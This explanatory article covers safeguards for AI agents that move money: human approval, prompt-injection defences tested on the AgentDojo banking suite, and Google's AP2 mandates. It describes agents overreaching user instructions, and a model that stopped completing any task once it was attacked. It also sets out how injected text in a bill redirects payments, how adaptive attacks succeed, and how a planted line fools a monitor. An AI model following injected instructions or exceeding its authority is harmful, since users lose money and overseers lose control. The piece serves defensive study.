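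The hard limits still applied. One blocked any order above $2 billion in a single stock, and another blocked any order above 200 million shares. PTE then displayed a final confirmation of the remaining 291 orders, with a total of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders went to a program that sells shares in small portions over the day. The FCA traces what happened to the basket:

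| Step | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in PTE blocked | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No automatic control stopped | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after the first warning. A European share index fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the sale starting. Citigroup lost $48 million.

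A hard limit on the basket's total value would have blocked the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had none. A limit of $2 billion on each stock would in principle have allowed almost $698 billion across 349 stocks. The Market Access Rule requires American brokers to consider totals for the same reason. Citigroup gave London the $4 billion limit 11 days after the error, and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

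A limit is a hard limit only if the people it restrains can't change it. The PRA found that traders on another Citigroup desk had changed a control on maximum order value 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

The teams assigned to watch for bad orders did not stop this one. One team was on leave, and the staff covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Software used by another team filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the mistake while using a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded a different trade correctly. The trader expected a position that would gain from rising prices but found a large and growing one that would gain from falling prices. This was an informal reconciliation, and it worked for the same reason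 as Citibank's in 2020.

The FCA fined the brokerage £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs to see what an action will do as well as what someone typed. The Revlon team checked account fields, but they needed to know how much money would leave the bank. Software that asks people to approve an agent's commands sometimes has the same fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the approval request showed a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

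Seeing the effect may not be enough, because PTE's last window showed the correct total of $196 billion. The trader had already checked a figure that seemed right and probably clicked "OK" out of habit. A window showing the intended $58 million beside the actual total would have been harder to misread. For the faulty UPDATE that closes dormant accounts, a good approval request would show that the statement will close 40,000 accounts and that the user asked for 40. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that requests should also show whether the action can be undone.

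An independent check requires more than a second login. In 2022, PTE showed its warnings to the person who had made the mistake and had not noticed it. In 2020, different people reviewed the payment, but they shared a false belief, and the approver read the checker's description of the payment. An agent can create the same problem if it writes the summary that a person approves. If it has misread an invoice, its summary will probably repeat the error. The harness should instead take the payee and amount from the tool call and show them next to the original invoice.

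Approvers also need enough time to investigate. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a Citigroup client's purchase and matching sale because both orders were too large. With the closing auction under way, Citigroup staff split the purchase in two and sent one part, but they didn't see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring system did not rank alerts by size or link the two orders. When an agent requests an instant payment, the harness has to hold the tool call until the approver has finished investigating.

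Finally, most alerts should be worth reading, because people who have approved many harmless requests tend to stop examining new ones. This is called approval fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent run everything without asking. They accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

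### How often people catch an agent's errors

Anthropic has published the largest measurements, from its coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust in the agent. Users of Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when they see a whole task at once. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the rates for plans and requests don't measure the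 same thing.

Planting an error is a better test. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

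Anthropic's automated, model-based check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Only six of the testers' 143 refusals were of commands the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. People could probably add more than this, because someone who sees only a few doubtful requests a day might read them more carefully.

The study has other limits. Anthropic published the results while promoting the automated check. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command would have no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own company's database. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

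People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on a model's automatic review, and a third wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do, what it had to ask about and what it must never do.

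Participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than those who judged each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules rarely decided whether an action went ahead, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked.

Based on Yan's figures, people who judged each action blocked roughly 60 per cent of the overreach, compared with 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, while Anthropic's testers faced one bad command in a long series of ordinary ones. Yan's participants also judged everyday actions instead of computer commands. Most of a real payment agent's requests should be correct, so in that respect it probably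 resembles Anthropic's study more closely. However, some approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes, since a user can welcome an action they didn't request.

### The case for keeping approval

These numbers don't rule out a case for human approval. People catch some errors, and the AllPath operator refused two proposals that had passed every check in code. The numbers also come from routine approval of many small requests. A company could instead require approval only for rare and expensive actions, and give the approver the time and information to judge them. Supervisors have begun to suggest which actions should require approval.

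Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It concedes in its March article that the automated check is arguably worse for somebody who carefully examines every action. The company can't tell from its data how many users are that careful.

Approval also makes a named person responsible for a decision, so that person has a reason to look closely and investigators know whom to ask afterwards. But the company remains responsible too. The PRA accepted that the trader's typing error was the immediate cause of the 2022 incident, but still fined the firm because its controls should have stopped the basket. An employee asked to approve 200 agent requests an hour has little time to examine each one, so recording the employee's name mostly gives the company someone to blame.

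Protection against fraud depends less on how well people spot errors. If the bank releases a payment only after a person approves it through a separate login that the agent can't use, the agent can't send money by itself, whatever has gone wrong with it. The person may still approve a fraudulent payment.

A refusal also has to cover the purpose of an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* discusses what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. If an approver refuses a $5,000 payment because the supplier looks suspicious, the harness should also block two $2,500 payments to the same account.

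## Hidden instructions in the AgentDojo test bank

The losses at PocketOS, Knight and Citigroup were accidents, but an agent can also pay the wrong account because somebody deliberately misled it. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that an agent reads, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker does not need the user's password or a fault in the bank's software.

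### A bill with a second message

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a file named `bill.txt`. The bill is for $98 and gives the supplier's account number, but an attacker has added an instruction to the file for the agent to send $900 to another account. When the agent uses a tool to read the file, the harness adds the whole text to the model's input. The model may then propose two payments, one to the supplier and one to the attacker.

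Databases avoid the equivalent problem by keeping commands and data apart. A program can send PostgreSQL a statement and a customer's name separately, and PostgreSQL will store a name that contains DROP TABLE without running it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Developers can label which passages came from the user and which from a tool, and train a model to give the user priority. But the model processes the labels as text too, and the training only makes it less likely to follow instructions in a tool's output. Developers also can't tell the agent to ignore everything in the file, because it needs the account number and the amount to pay the bill.

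The bank has little reason to question the $900 payment because the agent uses the customer's credential, the account exists, and the payment order is correctly formed. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Stronger proof of the user's identity doesn't stop injected instructions either. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that verifies a cryptographic signature on every message from the user. In its banking test, the signature check stopped no attacks, because the injected text took effect under the real user's identity, and the blocking came from a separate list of known payees.

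### The banking suite

AgentDojo is a set of four simulated applications in which researchers test agents against prompt injection. Its banking application gives the agent 11 tools. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists most of them. Some read the account number, the balance, the user's details, past and scheduled transactions, or a file. Others send money, schedule a payment or change a scheduled one.

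The suite has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases. Debenedetti and colleagues score usefulness and security separately:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite the injected text.
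- The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code determines these scores by checking the simulated accounts after each run. Injected text that misleads the agent might also mislead a language model doing the scoring.

The code has at least one bug. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that a check meant to examine a payment's subject line accepts any transfer to the attacker because of a misplaced operator. Any such transfer still sends money to the wrong person, so the bug matters only for goals that also involve the subject line.

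A low attack success rate can also be misleading because the agent may never have seen the injected text. In the same paper's small banking trial, the agent sent money to the attacker in four of six attacked runs, both with and without a scanner for injected text. In the other two runs, it never called the tool that would have shown it the text.

### How recent models do without a defence

In 2024, the benchmark's standard attack, `important_instructions`, succeeded against GPT-4o in 48 per cent of cases across all four suites. Results for newer models under the same attack vary widely. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, released in 2025, carried out the attacker's goal in 43.1 per cent of the banking cases, and that Qwen3.6-35B, a newer open-weight model, did so in 27.8 per cent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack succeeded against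 Claude Sonnet 4 in 6.8 per cent of cases across all four suites.

GPT-4.1 also completed the user's task in 83.3 per cent of the attacked banking cases. This rate and the attack success rate add up to more than 100 per cent, so in at least 38 of the 144 cases the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. A user who checked only that their own task was done would have missed the attack in those cases.

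Kodathala found no successful attacks on Anthropic's Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each tested on 20 banking cases with no defence. Zero successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent. The gateway blocked seven actions that agents using the two models attempted for the attacker, including payments and password changes. Those attempts make a true rate of zero unlikely, though some may not have been enough to complete the attacker's goal.

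Fable 5 completed every user task when there was no attack, but none when there was one. Kodathala doesn't explain why. If the model stops working when it detects injected text, the user keeps their money, but anyone who can add a line to a bill can prevent the agent from paying it.

A zero attack success rate that depends on the model's refusals may not carry over to other tests. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a set-up with DeepSeek's chat model in which no attacks succeeded in the researchers' own tests, because the model refused. On the full banking suite, with four kinds of attack, 1.9 per cent of attacks succeeded.

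### A rule about payees and amounts

*Progent* puts a deterministic check between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and the check refuses any tool call that no rule allows. For the electricity bill, a company could write something like this:

```
allow read_file   when path == "bill.txt"
allow send_money  when recipient in known_payees and amount <= 200
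```

The agent reads the file and proposes to send $900 to the attacker. That account isn't on the list, so the check blocks the payment and returns an error with an instruction to continue the user's task. The agent then proposes to send $98 to the supplier. If the supplier is on the list, the payment goes through.

Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so *Progent* can have a language model write them. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. After a tool returns new information, the model may propose a change to the policy. A solver, a program that can settle questions in formal logic, then checks whether the new policy allows any tool call that the old one refused. If so, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect at once.

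The electricity bill is hard for this method to handle because the request doesn't name the supplier. If the first policy allows payments to any account, it also allows payments to the attacker. If it allows none, the agent has to ask for permission after reading the bill, when the injected text may already have influenced the policy change the model proposes. The approver then has to check the payee against the bill, and human approval can fail, as it did at Citigroup.

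Shi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on all four suites. To imitate a careless user, they used an approver that accepted every change, and the attack success rate still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion. Only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

### A rule about where the payee came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Tramèr and others introduced in 2025, follows each value from its source to the tool call that uses it. One language model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program:

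```
text = read_file("bill.txt")
bill = extract(text, "account, amount")
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

A second model, which has no tools, reads the file and fills in the account and amount. The planner never receives the file's contents, so the injected passage can't make it add a second `send_money` call. But the passage could still cause the second model to return the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's.

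The system deals with this by labeling each value as trusted or untrusted. Under the rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), anything derived partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies a slightly looser version of CaMeL's policies to the AgentDojo bank. File contents are untrusted, and a payment's recipient must be trusted. The account number came from the file, so the system refuses the payment, whichever account the second model returned.

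It therefore refuses the genuine bill too. To get the bill paid, the user would have to type the account number, or the program would have to take it from a trusted record such as the user's saved payees. The amount can still come from the bill, because the payment rule in *The LLMbda Calculus* doesn't require the amount to be trusted.

Here is how the two rules treat some versions of the bill:

| Payment | Known payees, up to $200 | Recipient must be trusted |
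|---|---|---|
| $900 to the attacker, in addition to the bill | Refused | Never proposed |
| $98 to the attacker instead of the supplier | Refused | Refused |
| $98 to a supplier the user has saved | Allowed | Allowed only if the account number comes from the saved record |
| $98 to a new supplier | Refused | Refused |
| $190 to a saved supplier, after injected text has raised the amount | Allowed | Allowed if the account number comes from the saved record |

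In the last case the supplier is overpaid, which would benefit a dishonest supplier. A lower limit on the amount would help, but it would also block legitimate payments in months when the bill is high.

### Security and usefulness on the banking suite

Hempel and colleagues ran both systems on the 144 banking cases, using the same software and the standard attack:

| Agent model | Defence | Attack success | User task completed under attack |
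|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 43.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Progent | 9.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | None | 27.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Progent | 8.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | CaMeL | 0.0% | 36.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but left nearly two thirds of the user tasks undone. With GPT-4.1, Progent let 14 attacks through but reduced task completion much less than CaMeL did. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once and were comparing these systems with their own, so small differences in the table mean little. They also ran every test without a user who could approve a blocked payment. This probably hurt CaMeL most, since a person could have approved many of the genuine bills it blocked.

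Simpler defences did worse on GPT-4.1. Marking outside text as data left the attack success rate at 45.1 per cent, and repeating the user's request after that text left it at 36.8 per cent. Using a classifier to detect injected instructions cut it to 3.5 per cent, but the agent then completed only 30.6 per cent of the user tasks.

Hempel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 11.5 per cent for Progent across all four suites, while its developers reported 1.0 per cent. The two teams used different agent models and software, and their results do not show what caused the gap. Progent did better with hand-written policies. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 59.7 per cent of user tasks under attack in the banking suite. The lack of successful attacks may be partly due to the model itself.

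### Paying someone for the first time

Businesses have to pay new suppliers, and they normally get the account numbers from documents the suppliers send. Both rules refuse such payments by design. Kodathala's known-payee list blocked one legitimate first payment, which lowered benign utility from 100 to 80 per cent for both models. This implies that the test had only about five user tasks, so the percentage is very rough. But the problem is common in the full suite too. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that extends AgentDojo, finds that 11 of the 16 banking tasks leave some argument for the agent to fill in, and only four specify every argument.

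When a company takes on a new supplier, an employee can separately phone the supplier on a number from another source, confirm the account and add it to the list of approved payees. The agent can then pay that supplier's bills without asking. This works well when there are few legitimate payees. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed fixed tool calls from 20 attacked and 20 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. A check modelled on CaMeL stopped every attack but rejected five of the ordinary tasks. A Progent-style list of approved domains rejected no ordinary tasks and did about as well on the attacks, because it covered the small set of domains that the tasks needed. A consumer who buys from a different shop each week can instead use signed payment mandates to record what they have authorised.

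A looser rule on origins would also allow payments to new suppliers. One policy in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) requires the decision to call a tool to come from trusted text but does not restrict where the tool's arguments come from. It would allow the electricity bill payment because the user asked for one. It would also allow a payment to the attacker if the injected text had replaced the supplier's account number with the attacker's.

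*Kairos* leaves such cases to a language model. Its policy releases an action at once if the values in it come from trusted sources. It holds other actions and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue, and a separate model later compares the held actions with the user's request. On the banking suite with GPT-4.1, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 82.6 per cent of user tasks. When Hempel and colleagues removed the second model and refused every doubtful action, the share of tasks completed without an attack present fell from 85.1 to 42.7 per cent across the four suites, while attack success hardly changed. The strict rule on origins therefore provided most of the protection, and the second model let the agent complete tasks that the rule alone would have blocked.

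That model has to read the untrusted text to judge the payment, so an attacker can try to persuade it too.

### Trusted sources that contain outside text

Tracking origins works only if the labels are right. If a company treats a whole page from its accounting system as trusted, it also trusts any note on that page typed by a supplier. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested 40 attacks of this kind, in which a trusted document contained a block of outside text. A check that relied only on the document's origin let all 40 through.

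Even a correct label doesn't show whether the user wanted the payment. *AgentSentry* (2026) points out that harmless and injected content can arrive through the same authorised tool and so have similar origins. A real bill and a forged one may both come as email attachments.

*Kairos* also can't look inside the agent, so it infers where a value came from by comparing it with earlier text, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The comparison fails if the agent rewrites the value in another form. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise values.

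The list of known payees can also be wrong. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studied a monitor that trusted any payee who had appeared earlier in the agent's record. The researchers added one line naming the attacker to runs that the monitor had flagged. This reversed 99 per cent of its verdicts in AgentDojo's office suite, where the monitor applied the same idea to email contacts. Their remedy is to accept a payee only from the reply to a lookup that the agent made, for example in the bank's directory. A company could go further and keep the list where only its employees can change it.

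### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide what each tool's arguments mean and which ones matter. The check in *The Same Zero* looked for recipients in fields with singular names such as `recipient` and `email`. AgentDojo's email tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the check missed all three. A programmer who notices this can fix it in a minute, but the check raises no error to reveal it. The system in *Bounded Agents* needs a separate classification of actions, restrictions and keywords for each of the four applications.

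Users may not write good rules either. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote permissions in advance blocked less overreach than people who judged each action. A language model that writes the rules has to predict what the task will need, which is harder when the agent discovers its next step as it goes. Hempel and colleagues cite results from AgentDyn, a benchmark of such open-ended tasks. When nobody was attacking it, GPT-4o completed 53.3 per cent of tasks without a defence and 6.7 per cent with Progent.

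These rules also address a narrower problem than bank controls do. An agent that misreads $98 as $89 on a legitimate bill passes both checks, so researchers need different experiments to measure such mistakes.

### Attackers who adapt

The standard AgentDojo attack is the same for every defence, whereas a real attacker can check whether the money arrived and try again with a different attack. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and built the benchmark so that others could add adaptive attacks, but many later papers report results only for fixed attacks.

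Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which tested several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded in 21.7 per cent of cases on average and the best adaptive attack in 41.8 per cent. Larger models can fail too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal every secret they had been given. A filter in ordinary code that checked the models' answers before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That test involved secrets rather than payments, but it supports putting the final check outside the model.

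A deterministic check rejects any account that isn't on its list, however an injection is worded. An attacker can still target the models around the check, such as the one that proposes new rules for Progent or the one that judges doubtful payments in *Kairos*. Hempel and colleagues report that an attacker using a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds succeeded in 52.4 per cent of cases against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 per cent with Progent and 8.8 per cent with *Kairos*. They describe these rates as a lower bound, because the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked.

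A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, tried an adaptive attack that almost never succeeded. The attacking program therefore had nothing to learn from, so the paper does not count the result as evidence for its method.

The attacks that still worked against *Kairos* exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. If a user asks an agent to "do whatever the landlord's letter says", and someone has added a payment request to the letter, the judging model can reasonably classify the payment as authorised by the user.

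## Signed payment mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A consumer may want an agent to buy from a shop that is not on any list of known payees. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, handles such purchases with mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its passwordless login standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance announced a working group on agent payments in April 2026, and that the group will also draw on a framework from Mastercard. The group may change the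 protocol's current version, 0.2.

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. Other parties must use deterministic code to check each purchase against the mandates.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. If somebody changes even one digit of the document, the check fails.

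Each purchase involves two mandates:

- The checkout mandate covers the goods. The agent sends it to the merchant.
- The payment mandate covers the money. The agent sends it to the credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that holds the user's payment details.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, such as a maximum price. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase at a final price.

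The agent drafts the mandates, but the user approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface. This is a screen, for example in a wallet app, that must be controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model.

### Buying shoes while the user is away

In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the shoes cost $120 on Monday, the user can leave the agent to wait for a sale.

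1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of a particular shoe, in size 9, from either of two shops. The payment mandate allows up to $99.99 to either shop from the user's card. It also contains a hash of the checkout mandate, a short code computed from the contents, which ties the two together.
2. The trusted surface displays the conditions. The user confirms them with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each mandate includes the agent's public key, so nobody without the agent's secret key can use it.
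3. On Thursday, one of the shops cuts the price to $95. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout that lists the shoes and the total.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this cart. It signs both with its own key and includes a hash of the shop's checkout in each.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a token for this one payment.
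6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the mandates and asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, assigns the checks as follows:

| Party | What it receives | What it checks |
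|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout mandates | Signatures, goods, quantity, permitted shops, and whether the cart has changed |
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Payment mandates | Signatures, amount, payee, card and dates |
| Merchant's payment processor | Token from the merchant | Whether the payment belongs to this checkout |

The bank that issued the card does not have to check a mandate unless it is also the credential provider. It approves or declines the card payment as usual. The shop may tell the bank that an agent was involved, and the bank can ask the user to confirm.

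PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a payments conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. AP2 only partly solves this. A bank that receives the payment mandate learns the limits on the amount and the payee, but not which items the shopper permitted. AP2 sends that list to the shop instead, to protect the user's privacy.

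### When the user is present

If the user stays in the session, the agent first gets the shop's signed checkout. The trusted surface then displays the exact shoes, shop and price, and the user's approval creates closed mandates without needing an open mandate. The agent's signature doesn't authorise anything.

According to the specification, an ordinary web checkout can often serve the same purpose as the mandates, because the user sees the final cart either way. The mandates are most useful when the user is absent.

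A merchant can also require an absent user to approve the final purchase personally. It does this by returning an error when it can't tell whether a cart meets the conditions.

### What a verifier can and can't detect

For the shoes, the checks would deal with deviations like this:

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Tries to pay $105 | The credential provider refuses |
| Orders two pairs | The shop refuses |
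| Orders a different shoe for $95 | The shop refuses |
| Uses a shop that is not on the list | Both refuse |
| Pays $95 when the other permitted shop charges $80 | Allowed |
| Buys the shoes after the user has bought a pair elsewhere | Allowed until the mandate expires |
| Buys the wrong shoes because it put them in the original mandate | Allowed |
| Finds the shoes for $97 plus $8 delivery | Refused, although the user might have wanted them |

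In the $80 case, the agent makes a poor choice that the mandate allows. Text injected into a product page could cause this, or the agent may not have looked at the other shop. The documentation claims only that the mandate limits the damage from such a choice. Here the user can lose at most $99.99, provided the agent can use the mandate only once.

If the mandate names the wrong shoes, the agent has misunderstood the user and the user has approved the mistake. The trusted surface is meant to prevent this by showing the user the draft, but the agent wrote that draft. If the user glances at a product code and approves it with a thumbprint, every later check will pass because the purchase matches the mandate. Citibank's checkers similarly approved payment details without realising what those details would do.

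The $97 shoes are a case of false refusal, because the user set a limit on the price of the shoes but AP2's limit applies to the whole payment, including delivery. An agent could ask the user on Monday whether the limit includes delivery.

AP2 can also check only what its conditions can express. Another example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. A verifier can compare the total with $1,000, but none of the standard conditions describes "near the stage". The agent could list acceptable seats in advance if it knows their codes. Developers may define new conditions, but a verifier must reject any it doesn't recognise.

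Even a simple price limit can be misread, because the documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and one example writes $200 as 20000. Another example sets the maximum at 100.50, which would be about one dollar. The separate condition for a total budget uses 1000.00 as its example and doesn't state a unit. A verifier that read cents as dollars would raise the shoe buyer's limit from $99.99 to $9,999. Similar confusions led to Citigroup's $444 billion basket and AllPath's ineffective 12 per cent cap.

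### Who vouches for the user's consent

The user's signature can take two forms. The trusted surface can sign with a digital credential that an outside organisation, such as a bank, has issued to the user. Alternatively, the agent's provider can sign with its own key to confirm that the user agreed, but AP2 requires the provider to keep that key away from the agent.

The second version is simpler, but it provides weaker evidence in some disputes. If a user says they never approved the shoes, the evidence that they did is a signature from the company whose agent bought them. AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles. A company could run the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet, and the mandate would then pass between departments with a common interest. Banks use maker-checker to avoid this arrangement.

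The merchant checks the goods, but it too has an interest, because it profits from the sale. A dishonest merchant on the permitted list could accept an order for the wrong shoes, and the credential provider would see only a permitted payee and an amount under $100. The user could still prove the mismatch later, because the signed mandates record the permitted shoes and the ones in the cart.

### Retries and double payments

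A valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is using a mandate for the first time. Agents that pay without AP2 can also repeat a payment by mistake. Suppose an agent tells a bank to pay a $400 invoice. The bank sends the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the harness can't tell whether the payment went through. If it sends the order again, the bank pays the supplier a second $400.

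As with duplicate share orders, the bank can't simply block identical payments, because some are intentional. An idempotency key, a unique identifier for one intended payment, tells it which case it is dealing with:

1. The harness creates a key, such as `invoice-8841`, and saves it before the first attempt.
2. It sends the key with the payment order.
3. The bank records the key and the payment in one database transaction.
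4. If another order arrives with the same key, the bank doesn't pay again. It returns the result of the first order.

If the first order never reached the bank, the bank has not seen the key when the second order arrives, so it makes the payment. The harness can therefore retry safely in either case.

Idempotency keys don't prevent duplicate payments if each retry gets a new key, which can easily happen when the language model writes the key as part of its tool call. The harness should create the key instead, preferably from something that identifies the debt, such as the invoice number. This also protects against an agent that restarts, finds the invoice still marked unpaid and tries to pay it again. But if a different invoice gets the same key, the bank treats the new payment as a repeat and doesn't make it.

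A key works only with the service that recorded it. If the agent switches from the bank transfer to a card, the card company has no record of the key `invoice-8841`. Services may also delete old keys, so a retry months later could pay again.

Each closed payment mandate in AP2 carries the hash of the shop's checkout. A provider can use this hash to recognise a second request for the same cart, although AP2 has no field called an idempotency key. If the agent fills a new cart with the same shoes, the hash will be different and the provider won't recognise the repeat. For an instruction like "buy one pair", the hash of the open mandate would be a better key, because it stays the same whichever cart the agent fills.

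Under AP2, an agent may not use the same open mandate for a second checkout until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. But the documentation makes the agent's "non-deterministic portion" responsible for this, meaning the language model, which AP2 treats as untrusted. This may be a mistake, because another passage suggests that deterministic code should check each closed mandate before signing it.

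Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If they accept both, a hijacked agent could order the shoes from both permitted shops at $95 each and spend $190 under a limit of $99.99. Users who want regular purchases can set a budget and a number of repeats, which requires someone to keep a running total, as a broker does for a cumulative limit.

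### Strong customer authentication

European and British law asks for more than a signature. Payment providers must apply strong customer authentication when a user starts an electronic payment, as Freshfields (2026) explains. The user has to prove their identity with at least two independent elements from these groups:

- something they know, such as a password
- something they possess, such as a phone
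- something they are, such as a fingerprint.

The payer must also be made aware of the amount and the payee, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*. For online payments, the rules generally require the provider to link the authentication to that amount and payee, a requirement lawyers call dynamic linking. If malware changes the payee after the customer confirms, the confirmation is no longer valid.

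These rules work well for a purchase with the user present, because the trusted surface can display "$95 to this shop" and prompt for a fingerprint on the user's own phone.

Payment authentication requirements are hard to meet when an agent makes a purchase in the user's absence. Suppose the user gives instructions on Monday and the agent buys on Thursday. On Monday the user can authenticate with a fingerprint and a phone, but knows only a maximum amount and two possible payees. By Thursday the amount and payee are certain, but the user is absent and the agent cannot supply the fingerprint. Pinsent Masons quotes a lawyer, Tilbury, who sees the same difficulty but says there are ways to meet the requirements.

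The simplest fix is to ask the user on Thursday, but then the agent can't buy the shoes while the user is asleep. Narrower mandates would help a little. If the user approves exactly $95 to one shop, they know the price and the shop on Monday, but the agent will miss a sale at $94.

Another route is the one used for subscriptions, where the customer authenticates when setting up an arrangement and the merchant then collects later payments without asking each time. Ashurst notes that strong customer authentication is required both when an agent starts a payment for the payer and when it sets up an arrangement of this kind. The shoe purchase may not qualify as a payment started by the merchant, because the buyer's agent decides when to buy. Some payments are also exempt, including some low-value ones, but a provider can't count on an exemption for every purchase.

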